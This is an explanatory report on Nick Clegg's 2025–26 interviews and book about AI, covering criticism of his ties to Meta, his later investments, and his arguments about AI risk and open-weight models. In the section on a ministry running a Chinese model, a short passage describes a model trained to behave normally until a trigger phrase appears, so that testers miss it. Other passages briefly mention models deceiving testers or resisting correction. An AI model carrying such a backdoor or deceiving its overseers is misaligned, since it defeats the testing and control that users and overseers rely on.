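# Nick Clegg's interviews on AI for "How to Save the Internet"

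## Nick Clegg, the book and the interviews

Sir Nick Clegg is a former British deputy prime minister who spent six years as a senior executive at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He published *How to Save the Internet* in September 2025, eight months after Meta announced his departure, and discussed it that autumn with journalists, podcasters and public audiences. Much of the discussion was about artificial intelligence. Clegg argued that fears of AI are exaggerated, that companies do good when they release their models openly, as Meta did with Llama, and that the large democracies should agree on common rules through what he calls a digital democracies alliance.

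### From Westminster to Meta

Clegg began his career in Brussels, where he spent five years as a European Commission official and five as a member of the European Parliament. He won a seat at Westminster in 2005, became leader of the Liberal Democrats in 2007, and was deputy prime minister in David Cameron's coalition government from 2010 to 2015. His party then fell from 57 seats to eight, and he lost his own seat in 2017.

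Facebook, now Meta, hired him the following year, when it was in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. He started as vice president for global affairs and communications and became president of global affairs in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's global policy chief* (2025). He made the company's main policy decisions and represented it to governments. He helped create the Oversight Board, an independent panel that rules on disputed content decisions, and was, in his word, "instrumental" in suspending Donald Trump from Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

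He also spoke for Meta as it became an AI company. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To write, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. A likely continuation need not be true, which is roughly what Clegg means when he calls the technology a "probabilistic machine". Meta distinguished itself by releasing Llama as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. In July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, Clegg was already playing down the technology, calling LLMs "quite stupid" and complaining of "hype running ahead of the technology", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I.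 large language models are actually…*.

Meta announced on 2 January 2025 that Clegg would leave and that his deputy, Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, would succeed him. Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025) placed the change in the context of Trump's approaching second inauguration. In his statement that day, Clegg said only that it was "the right time for me to move on". In September, he told the Liberal Democrat conference in Bournemouth that he "chose to leave" because he feared he was becoming "an insider", and because Silicon Valley had decided after the 2024 election to tie itself to the Trump administration, where he "wouldn't have been very helpful".

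Will Dunn, who was in the hall for the New Statesman, noted that to an outsider Meta might seem to have dropped the man who suspended Trump so that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could repair relations with the president. *Nick Clegg saves the internet* (Dunn, 2025) offers no evidence about whether Clegg or Meta initiated the departure. Both this version and Clegg's link it to Trump's return.

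### What the book argues

The book's subtitle is *The Threat to Global Connection in the Age of AI and Political Conflict*, and its thesis is that the open internet is breaking up along national borders. Digital technologies work across borders, while governments from Modi's to Trump's are trying to reassert control over whatever escapes their jurisdiction. Clegg described two near misses to the interview site Thought Economics. One was a legal clash between the United States and the European Union that could have removed the basis for transatlantic data transfers. The other was an Indian proposal to keep all data that platforms collected in India within the country. AI makes the problem more serious because its development draws on data, research and computing infrastructure that countries may decide to stop sharing. If America hoards its AI, Clegg writes in a passage quoted by Albergotti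 (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, rivals and allies will build their own industries and many will turn to China for help. He worries most about India. If it walled off its internet as China has, he told Inskeep (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg talks about his new book*, the global internet "would basically be dead".

### The interviews

The first broadcast interview was The News Agents' *Nick Clegg* (2025), an episode of a British podcast. Two more conversations came out on 10 September. In The Master Investor Podcast's *Nick Clegg* (2025), he explained his scepticism about AI hype. Intelligence Squared's *Nick Clegg on Meta, AI and the Battle for Big Tech* (2025) is the first half of a conversation with the journalist Kamal Ahmed. A week later he discussed "rules of the road" for AI with the Washington AI Network, in Audioboom's *Sir Nick Clegg on AI Rules, U.S. and U.K.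 Leadership*. Institute for Government's *Sir Nick Clegg in conversation* (2025) is a recording of the Bournemouth session, and LSE's *How to save the internet* (2025) is a recording of a talk at the London School of Economics. The title of Big Technology Podcast's *Can We Trust Silicon Valley With Superintelligence?* refers to AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

| Date (2025) | Outlet and host | Format | AI subjects | Text available |
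|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | The News Agents | Podcast | AI, alongside elections and children's safety | Recording |
| 3 September | Semafor, Albergotti | Article based on an interview | American dominance in AI; legal liability for chatbots | Selected quotations |
| 10 September | The Master Investor Podcast, Wilfred Frost | Podcast | AI hype; China's lead; a suicide after conversations with ChatGPT | Recording |
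| 10 September | Intelligence Squared, Kamal Ahmed | Live event, released as a two-part podcast | AI within a wider defence of Big Tech | Recording |
| 17 September | Washington AI Network on Audioboom, Tammy Haddad | Podcast | AI rules; the US–China race; India's "swing vote" | Recording |
| 21 September | Institute for Government, Hannah White | Party conference event | Big tech, AI and political conflict | Recording |
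| 8 October | LSE, Larry Kramer | Public talk | The book's case for global cooperation | Recording |
| 16 October | Thought Economics, Vikas Shah | Written questions and answers | Limits of AI; transparency; digital sovereignty; AI agents | **Full text** |
| 17 November | NPR, Inskeep | Radio interview | AI competition; common rules; India | **Transcript** |
| Late 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Podcast | Superintelligence; tech money in Washington | Recording |

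Clegg also spoke to Paul Adamson, a commentator on European affairs, around the second week of September, and to the BBC's *Radical* on 13 November. The two full texts are the best evidence of what he thinks, because a reader can see the questions and his full answers. Semafor's article is useful, but Albergotti chose the quotations.

### The charge that Clegg still speaks for the industry

Hostile reviewers mostly made the same accusation, that Clegg had left Meta's payroll without leaving its side. Their grounds vary a good deal.

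Dunn's concern is Clegg's money and career. Dunn says Clegg cashed in £24.1 million in share options at Meta. DatacenterDynamics' *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's president of global affairs* gives a smaller sum, almost $19 million in shares sold, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Dunn also thinks the book reads like a cover letter for another job, and points out that the United States, whose companies already dominate the internet, would lead the book's proposed alliance. These are good reasons to check what Clegg says about the industry, but they do not show that any particular claim is wrong.

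In *Even now, Nick Clegg offers too little too late*, published in the Spectator, James Ball (2025) looked at what the book leaves out, which seems the better evidence. Clegg gives three reasons for taking the Facebook job (optimism about technology, the seriousness of the issues, and a wish to build bridges between politicians and executives) but doesn't mention the pay. He defends at length moderation and transparency policies that Meta had abandoned by the time the book appeared and, according to Ball, never addresses the reversal. Ball also found "much to agree with", including the warning about nationalism. When Inskeep later asked about the reversal, Clegg said politics may have played a part, defended Meta's right to adjust because "maybe we overdid it a bit", and then criticised companies that change their stance with each new president.

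The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025), writing in UnHerd, makes the objection that bears most directly on AI. She retells a scene Clegg imagines, in which the AI assistants of an ordinary couple, Clarice and Matteo, find the breakfast recipe, plan the drive to work, draft the emails and negotiate a new song for the morning alarm. Clegg presents this as empowerment, but Stock sees people who can no longer cook, navigate or write. She finds him equally relaxed about job losses, which he expects to come slowly and mainly in white-collar work, and about adults who prefer the company of machines. He writes that "we should find ways to accommodate these relationships".

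Stock thinks these passages assume that adults can examine their own wants and reject the ones they think worthless. On this assumption, people who keep using a product must endorse it on reflection, and its maker bears little blame. She replies that without some account of what a good human life is, people's second thoughts are no more reliable than their first. This is a serious objection to the book's liberalism, but it is weaker as proof of partiality, since someone with no connection to Meta could hold the same liberal view, though the view is certainly convenient for a company that sells AI companions.

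The Telegraph gave the book one star. In the lines Albergotti quotes, the reviewer, Sam Kriss, mockingly sums up Clegg's message: "Not only is AI not going to kill us all", it will also help to overcome gender inequality. Kriss is accusing Clegg of complacency, but the quoted lines contain no evidence about whose interests Clegg serves.

Much of the ill feeling comes from an older dispute over social media. Clegg says the main charges against the platforms, that their algorithms polarise, manipulate and harm people, are overstated or untrue. He accuses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wants restrictions on teenagers' access, of using "cherry-picked research". Dunn recalls that Clegg once defended leaving self-harm images on Instagram by saying they could help people to "make a cry for help", while worrying in private that the company looked evasive. Barrett's (2025) review is titled *In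 New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta*, which is typical of the response. A reader who thinks Clegg was wrong about Instagram has some reason to distrust his reassurances about chatbots, but the evidence about Instagram does not settle whether he is right about chatbots.

Diane Banks thinks such reviewers missed the point. In her favourable review, *How to Save the Internet by Nick Clegg*, she grants that Clegg had a co-writer, that the argument could be tighter and that Meta's lawyers probably read the manuscript. But she thinks the book is about the survival of the open internet, and that whether technology companies are "good" or "bad" is a detail by comparison. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a memoir. It is a weaker answer to Ball's complaint, because a book that proposes reforms to the platforms ought to mention that the author's old employer has just abandoned several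 of those reforms.

Clegg's own words fit the charge badly in one respect, because he often criticises Silicon Valley on matters where it has something to lose. He told Shah that the "Trump–Silicon Valley consensus" against regulation is "ludicrous", and that the law should require AI companies to be much more open about how they train their models. He told Albergotti that the industry had not grasped its legal exposure. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, may not protect a company from liability for its own chatbot's output. He also questioned what Meta was pursuing so fast in the AI race: "I think the company needs to do more on the why."

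The clearest break came a year later, at a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, when the interviewer raised reports that Zuckerberg had resisted a proposed independent standards body for AI. Clegg answered that he did not speak for Meta and had not followed those comments. He then said that the laboratories could not keep marking their "own homework" and called for baseline standards of testing, transparency and accountability that apply to everybody. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, adds that Clegg did not think this necessarily meant testing models before release. A month later Clegg dismissed technology leaders' warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole", as Lester (2026) reported in *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg*.

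The charge holds up reasonably well for Clegg's account of Meta's past and poorly for his views on regulation. It is hard to apply at all to his views on the limits of AI, which were much the same in 2023, when he was a Meta executive, and in 2025, when he was a private citizen. He may have been a sincere sceptic, or he may have grown used to the company's line.

### Business interests since Meta

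Clegg's present interests may matter more than his old ones. He acquired them after nearly all the interviews in the table. In October 2025 he told Shah where he would put his money "If I were an investor". On 10 December, Hiro Capital (2025), a venture capital firm in London and Luxembourg, announced that he had joined as a general partner, for a new fund aimed at young British and European companies that struggle to find capital to grow.

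That fund's first investment was in Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the laboratory of Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta and also advises Hiro. AMI is developing world models, AI systems meant to represent how the physical world behaves in order to predict the consequences of actions. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, with Hiro among the lead investors, according to Hiro Capital (2026). Hiro's managing partner said in Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026) that the firm contributed around €50 million.

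The stake could influence two of Clegg's arguments, that LLMs are more limited than people think and that Europe should leave the LLM race to others and concentrate on applications and world models. Both, if right, would favour AMI. But his doubts about LLMs predate the investment. He called them "quite stupid" more than two years before he joined Hiro, and in October 2025 he was predicting new kinds of AI "beyond the current LLM model".

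Nscale, by contrast, gains when LLM companies keep expanding. The British company builds data centres and rents out computing power, and it supplies infrastructure for OpenAI's data centre projects in Norway and Britain, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia-backed Nscale raises $2BN, appoints Sheryl Sandberg, Nick Clegg to board* (2026). Clegg joined its board in March 2026 as it raised $2 billion from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia, at a valuation of $14.6 billion (Nscale, 2026). Its founder, Josh Payne, calls the business "the engine of superintelligence", though Clegg objects to the word "superintelligence".

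Clegg's seat at Nscale could influence what he says about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run and govern the technology it depends on, because a government that wants its own computing capacity is a potential customer. It could also influence his remarks in Amsterdam about American data centres stopped by local opposition. He expected the backlash to worsen without common standards for AI, and a builder of data centres would benefit if it subsided. At least on sovereignty, his opinion again predates the post. He told Shah in October 2025 that he had become "more French" on the subject.

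The third company is Efekta, which sells an AI platform for teaching English. More than 4.5 million students use it, mostly of high-school age and in emerging markets such as Brazil and Rwanda. Clegg sits on its advisory board, and Efekta Education Group said his network would help it "engage policymakers". The role is relevant to his claim that AI could bring dramatic benefits in education, and to any view he takes on how governments should regulate AI in schools.

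Clegg also made the sovereignty argument at a roundtable that Efekta hosted, where he urged European companies to "push the boat out with this technology" and not leave it to American ones, according to The PIE News' *Nick Clegg urges Europe to get its act together on AI*. In April 2026 the New Statesman asked him whether he had discussed with Efekta what it would do if a government such as China's required its AI teacher to follow a policy of "patriotic education". Dunn (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* that he had not, and that he doubted the technology changed politicians' wish to see their worldview in the classroom.

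## Why Clegg says fears of AI are exaggerated

Clegg accepts that AI can cause harm, but he thinks people overrate what it can do and how quickly it will change their lives. He rejects outright the prediction that it will wipe out humanity. In his interviews he gives four largely independent arguments: that people panic over every new technology, that LLMs are more limited than they look, that "superintelligence" has no agreed meaning, and that the people who build AI have no special insight into its effects on society.

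### What he concedes

Clegg made his fullest concession in October 2025, when Vikas Shah of Thought Economics asked him whether governments were taking the risks of AI seriously enough. He agreed that deception was a serious problem. Fraudsters were already using these "immensely powerful" tools, he said, and there was a great deal of "AI slop" online. Somebody would have to start telling people "don't believe a damn thing you find online" unless they could verify it. He thinks labeling everything AI produces is hopeless because there will be too much of it, and would rather see labels on material that someone has verified as authentic.

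He also told Shah that AI would cause upheaval in some jobs and industries. A month earlier, he had told Albergotti that AI was a "minefield" that companies were moving too fast to think about.

Clegg's position on AI companions is less clear. The Big Technology Podcast episode has chapters called "Critique of AI Companions" and "The Future of AI Friends", but the titles don't show whether the critique was Clegg's or his host's. He may well have worries about AI companions, but his book's position that society should accommodate such relationships is closer to acceptance than to alarm.

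Fraud, fake content and lost jobs are harms that people cause by using AI. The gravest warnings are instead about an AI system that its makers cannot stop and that pursues aims they did not want. Clegg makes no concession to that worry, so the main test of his four arguments is how well they answer it.

### Bicycles, radio and video games

Clegg was comparing fears of AI to earlier scares while he was still at Meta. In November 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he told a London audience that he remembered a "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s, and that there had been others over radio, the bicycle and the internet. Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Clegg also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo each other with outlandish theories of AI going wrong.

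Two years later, he told Shah that "history, it seems, keeps repeating itself" and gave a longer list of past fears. He said people once thought bicycles were subversive for women because women sat astride them. As he remembers it, the Daily Mail warned that ten minutes of video games would turn a child into an axe murderer. Some of his friends had to leave the room during television advertisements for Crispy Pancakes because their parents feared the effect on their brains.

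Clegg's argument has some merit, because many such alarms were false, and that is a reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one. But he chose alarms that now look silly, and Shah did not challenge the choice. Doctors warned about asbestos and leaded petrol decades before governments acted, and they were right. If people fear both harmless and harmful inventions, their fear is poor evidence either way, and we have to examine the invention itself. Even Clegg's radio example partly undermines his case, because he recalls the fear that radio would become a tool for fascist propagandists, and it did in Germany in the 1930s.

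The analogy's second and more important weakness is that people control where a bicycle goes and what a radio plays, whereas an agentic AI system selects most of the steps in the tasks it carries out for users. Clegg knows this, since he told Shah that the industry was racing to build "ever more agentic experiences". His precedents are relevant to fears that AI will corrupt the young or coarsen public life, but they have little bearing on the fear that people will lose control of it.

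Clegg told Shah that the printing press was arguably more transformative than AI, and so was the mechanisation of farming, which moved most of humanity off the land. He called it "nonsense" to say that AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He may be right, but a smaller change can still cause a great deal of trouble for the people who live through it.

Clegg's argument is stronger when he talks about how slowly people adopt technology. In 2023 he recalled forecasts from ten years earlier that automated vehicles would have replaced every truck driver by then, but America was short of drivers. In October 2025 he told CNBC, in an interview republished by Newsio (2025), that Silicon Valley expects everybody to use on Thursday what it invents on Tuesday. He said desktop computing took 20 years to reach everyone after it became feasible. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will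 quickly replace office workers. It is a weaker reason to dismiss dangers that need only a few users. One criminal with a capable model can commit fraud or carry out a cyberattack, and an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready.

### The "probabilistic machine"

Of Clegg's arguments, his claim that AI is limited can be tested most directly against evidence. In July 2023 he described LLMs as "great gigantic auto-fill tools" with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all", according to Taylor. By October 2025 he was calling AI "undeniably powerful" but "still more flawed and limited than people think", and describing it as a "probabilistic machine, with all the errors that entails".

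Clegg does not explain why a machine that works with probabilities must be limited. The best reason to think so is that errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a hundred-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). By that reasoning, LLMs should do well at short tasks and fail at long ones.

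METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks largely involve software. Clegg is still right that the machines make errors, since they fail half the time at tasks of this length, but the errors have not limited them to short tasks.

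Mathematics is a harder case for Clegg, because "auto-fill" is no longer a useful description of systems that can solve long-standing problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month.

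Errors also matter less when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, and a program can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. After fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, which is above 99 per cent. Because the program rejects the incorrect proofs, an unreliable model can still produce reliable results. Clegg's warning about errors applies more strongly where answers are hard to check, as in much of law, medicine and politics.

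These results count against the forecast Clegg was making in 2025. His interviewers that year could not have asked him about them because the results did not yet exist.

Clegg hopes that world models will overcome the limits of LLMs, and he has invested in this view through LeCun's laboratory. "You'd use an LLM to talk to your domestic robot", he said in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, but an LLM that steered the robot around the house "would smash up the furniture". He may be right about robots, and neither software tasks nor proofs show otherwise. But this is weak reassurance, because fraud, hacking and AI research all happen on computers, where a system doesn't need to understand physical space. And if world models do overcome the limits he cites, those limits are temporary, and the systems that replace LLMs will give people more to worry about.

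Clegg's doubts about the market are separate from his views on AI's dangers, since investors can overpay for a technology that is both useful and dangerous. He told CNBC that AI companies had "unbelievable, crazy valuations" and that the chance of a correction was "pretty high", but that the technology would flourish anyway.

### The word "superintelligence"

Clegg objects that "superintelligence" has no agreed meaning, and he is right. CNBC's report gave the usual definition, AI that surpasses human intelligence, but that doesn't specify which tasks, which humans or how large a margin. Even a pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic. The vagueness is convenient for companies. An investor would struggle, for instance, to say what result would count as failure for the laboratory Zuckerberg set up in 2025 to pursue superintelligence.

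O'Sullivan (2025) shares the suspicion in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describing technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. If so, the word "superintelligence" helps them by making their product sound momentous and their leadership indispensable.

But a danger can be real even if the word for it is vague. Nobody can say how many trees make a forest, yet forest fires are real. People can also describe the danger without the word. An AI system might find flaws in software faster than engineers can repair them, or might resist correction while doing work that its owners no longer understand. Someone who doubts these possibilities has to argue about the systems rather than the vocabulary.

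In 2023 Clegg made a more substantial version of the argument. He said warnings of existential threats "relate to models that don't currently exist", by which he meant AI with "autonomy and agency" that could think for itself and reproduce itself. That was a reasonable description of 2023, but it was never a strong reply to a warning, because people usually warn about things that have not happened yet. It also soon became outdated. Agents now work for hours without supervision, and in November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister about AI building AI, which is close to the self-reproduction Clegg described. The letter does not prove that people will lose control of such systems, but it shows that the subject is now government business rather than speculation.

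### "Not philosopher kings"

Clegg made his last argument most sharply to Shah, saying that people should listen to tech leaders about AI and their companies but should not take their views on universal basic income as gospel. He called Sam Altman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google brilliant, but said "they're not philosopher kings", and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, "is not a labour market economist".

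The science writer Philip Ball (2026) goes further than Clegg. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Ball's view deserves weight because he is not a former Meta executive, and because the record of failed forecasts is real. It also explains why a company would advertise its own product as a threat to humanity, which Clegg's point about bicycles cannot.

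Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, offered one explanation in 2023. He said many large companies would find it "convenient" not to compete with open models, and fear of AI might lead to rules that spare them that competition. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". His reply also bears on Clegg's argument. Commercial motives might explain Altman's warnings, but they do not explain Hinton's, since he gave up his job to make them.

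Clegg's argument is strongest on the subject he chose, jobs and welfare, where knowing how to train a model is little help in predicting wages. It is much weaker on whether a model will deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon. Those are partly questions about the model, and Clegg himself says to listen to developers about AI. They have tested the model, often before anyone outside the company has seen it.

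The argument also applies to Clegg, who is neither an economist nor an engineer. Dunn suggests Clegg "is not the greatest judge of long-term consequences", and recalls that in 2010 Clegg opposed new nuclear power stations because they would not supply energy until 2022. Dunn does not report, in his article, putting this criticism to Clegg. It is fair, but no more decisive than Clegg's remarks about Amodei.

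Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

### From "quite stupid" to "apocalyptic hyperbole"

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had become much more intense. RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September the head of Anthropic called for companies to slow development, some people were warning that AI "could kill us all", and President Trump dismissed anti-AI rhetoric as "sick". Clegg replied at the end of October. Lester quotes him as using the phrase "apocalyptic hyperbole" and saying that the idea of AI evolving into a robot like Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator, which would "zap us all", was "just nonsense".

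Clegg's conclusion hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, though he no longer called the technology stupid. In 2023 he had warned against premature calls for regulation, but by September 2026 he wanted common standards for every laboratory. He had aimed his "Dutch auction" jibe of 2023 at AI's detractors, whereas in 2026 he was contradicting the heads of the companies that make AI.

Clegg's claim also became bolder. When he spoke of "models that don't currently exist", he was describing 2023, and later models could prove him wrong. He put no such time limit on "just nonsense". He may have been dismissing only the film robot, in which case few serious people would disagree with him. But the warnings that September were about misuse, security, jobs and technology that could outpace human control, none of which requires a robot.

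## Clegg's case for open AI models

Clegg first argued for releasing LLMs openly on the grounds that they were not very capable. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, he said it was safe to share because it fell far short of superintelligence. By April 2026 he was recommending that Britain run Chinese models on its own servers, for reasons that had little to do with the models' capabilities.

### What Meta gave away and what it kept

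A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, and together they determine how the model responds to text. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion of them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL used Llama 2 to build Meditron, a model for guiding clinical decisions, according to Meta's *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024). This spared them the cost of training a model from scratch.

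Critics object to calling Llama "open source", a phrase programmers use for software whose code anyone may read, change and use for any purpose. One reason is that Meta did not release the text it trained Llama on, and nobody can tell from the weights exactly which books and websites Meta used or what it filtered out. Another is the licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission and prohibited some uses. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that Llama does not meet.

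Soon afterwards, Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) announced that US defence agencies could use Llama, which it called "open source" throughout. Fortune (2024) took the post as an attempt to make Meta's version of open source the accepted one. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), a hostile essay on Clegg's book, uses the phrase "open(ish) source", which is roughly accurate.

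### The defence of Llama 2

Clegg told the BBC in July 2023 that he could "assert without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's Llama models were safer than any other open LLMs, as Taylor reported. He was comparing Llama only with other open models, and so avoided the harder question of whether anybody should release open models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought nobody should, and had described his own company's earlier openness as "wrong".

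Clegg also wrote an article for the Financial Times that year, in which he called openness "the best antidote" to fears about AI. But he added, as quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, that much more advanced AI might "necessitate a different response" if it became plausible, though there was time for the technology and the guardrails to develop. Models that work for hours without supervision are much closer to what he had in mind than Llama 2 was. However, a company can respond differently only to models it has not yet released.

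### Clegg's reasons for openness

Clegg supports open models partly because outsiders can examine them. He wrote in the Financial Times that openness "allows for collaboration, scrutiny and iteration". At Davos in January 2025, shortly after Meta announced his departure, he drew parallels with cybersecurity and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?* (2025).

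The comparison is only half right. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source software can usually point to the faulty line, and the project then offers everyone a corrected version. Nobody can locate a flaw in a model by reading its 70 billion numbers. Researchers do learn more from an open model, because they can experiment on its insides, for instance by switching parts off. But they cannot examine the training data, where they would first look for the origin of a bias. They also cannot make people who have already downloaded the model install a correction.

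His argument about power is more memorable. City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy* reported that he told an audience at Meta's London office in April 2024 that AI could not stay in the "clammy hands" of a few "very large and well-heeled companies in California". Meta, his employer, also fitted that description. He used the phrase "clammy hands" again at Davos, where he said that only a handful of Chinese and American companies had the money, chips, data and energy to build the underlying models.

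Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* that having a competitive model of your own is "a real backstop on how much rent somebody can charge you". He was talking about Meta, but a hospital that cannot build a model gets a similar backstop from one it can download. It still depends on somebody rich choosing to release the next one. Clegg came close to saying this in Amsterdam in September 2026. He said that generative AI empowers each individual but needs so much capital that it concentrates power in a few hands. Constantin reports that he called this a "power paradox".

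Clegg's remaining reason is that a country with the weights can run the model on its own machines. His 2024 post gives the example of IBM bringing Llama to data centres that national security agencies manage themselves. Most of the post is about American leadership, though. Clegg predicted that the world would settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and he wanted American models to beat Chinese ones so that the standard would be based on democratic values. He had already warned US officials in March 2024 against restricting open models. "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others", he said in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024).

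### A thin record from the book tour

Very little has been published about Clegg's views on open models during his promotion of the book. In his long interview with Thought Economics, he does not mention Llama, DeepSeek or open weights. He does call for companies to disclose how they train their models, but this is a different kind of openness from releasing weights, and Llama offered only part of it.

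Most of the other interviews are recordings, and neither LSE's description of its talk nor Washington AI Network's summary of its podcast mentions open models. Big Technology Podcast lists two chapters on Meta's strategy, where the subject may well have come up. Albergotti says the book proposes that America share AI infrastructure with its allies, which is different from giving model weights to everyone. Barrett dismisses the book's discussion of AI's future as "superficial, trite, or both".

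The gap is a pity, because Clegg's warning about a vacuum came true in 2025, even without an American ban on open models. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) recounts how investors panicked in January after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model that it had built cheaply and with few chips.

### "Not particularly squeamish"

Clegg first addressed Chinese models directly in an April 2026 interview with City AM. The British government had just launched a £500 million fund for home-grown AI companies. Clegg called the country's debate about AI sovereignty "slightly dishonest", because Britain has "relatively marginal relevance" in the contest between America and China, and "no one in their right mind" would train an LLM in Britain. He blamed expensive energy and the government's position on copyright. He said Britain had no "single steam engine we can call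 our own", and that he had "singularly failed" to interest Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves in the problem a year earlier.

Clegg thinks Britain relies on American technology to an "astonishing" degree, and he offers open models as a remedy. "The leading open source models are now all Chinese", he said, and he "would not be particularly squeamish" about using them. He said that in their "crude state" they might not give coherent answers about Tiananmen, but that Britain could run them for free, "in a sovereign way", and customise them. At the Efekta roundtable he also suggested backing European LLM laboratories, according to The PIE News.

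This is a considerable change from 2024, when he thought it essential that the world's open standard come from a democracy. He now treats the politics of a Chinese model as a defect that its user can manage. He no longer has Llama to promote, and he sits on the board of Nscale, which plans a large "sovereign" data centre in Essex. Nscale would gain if Britain took his advice. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, gave Britain similar advice, saying it could not rely on closed systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*).

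### A ministry with a Chinese model

Suppose a ministry wants AI to summarise letters from people claiming disability benefits. If officials pasted the letters into a Chinese company's public chatbot, the text would go to that company's servers. The ministry could instead download the model's weights and install them on machines in Britain with no internet connection. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. The ministry would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more if many officials used the model at once.

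The letters, the summaries and any examples the ministry uses for fine-tuning all stay on its own machines. The developer cannot read them, raise the price or switch the model off. Clegg is right that an open model gives the ministry this protection, whichever country the model comes from. A closed American model would leave the ministry more exposed, because the ministry would need continuing access to it. In June 2026 the G7 was discussing which "trusted partner" countries should have access to American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026).

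A tester can find the gap about Tiananmen in a minute, but would find it much harder to notice a model describing China's trade policy slightly too favorably across thousands of summaries. Fine-tuning on benefit letters would not correct that bias. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and testers who never typed the phrase would find nothing wrong. Neither risk seems large for benefit letters, but they would be good reasons to choose another model for diplomatic cables or for code that controls a power grid.

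The ministry also still depends on others. American companies design the chips. Even if the weights are free, the ministry has to pay for electricity, and Clegg says British energy is too expensive. The model also does not improve after it is downloaded. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Xi Jinping was promoting open-source AI to the BRICS group of emerging economies while Beijing considered curbs on China's own models. If Beijing stopped the releases, the ministry would keep the model it had but might never get a successor.

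### Objections to open release

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model from every user the same day, but it cannot do that once it has released a model's weights. Supporters of open models accept this. In July 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue, however, that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

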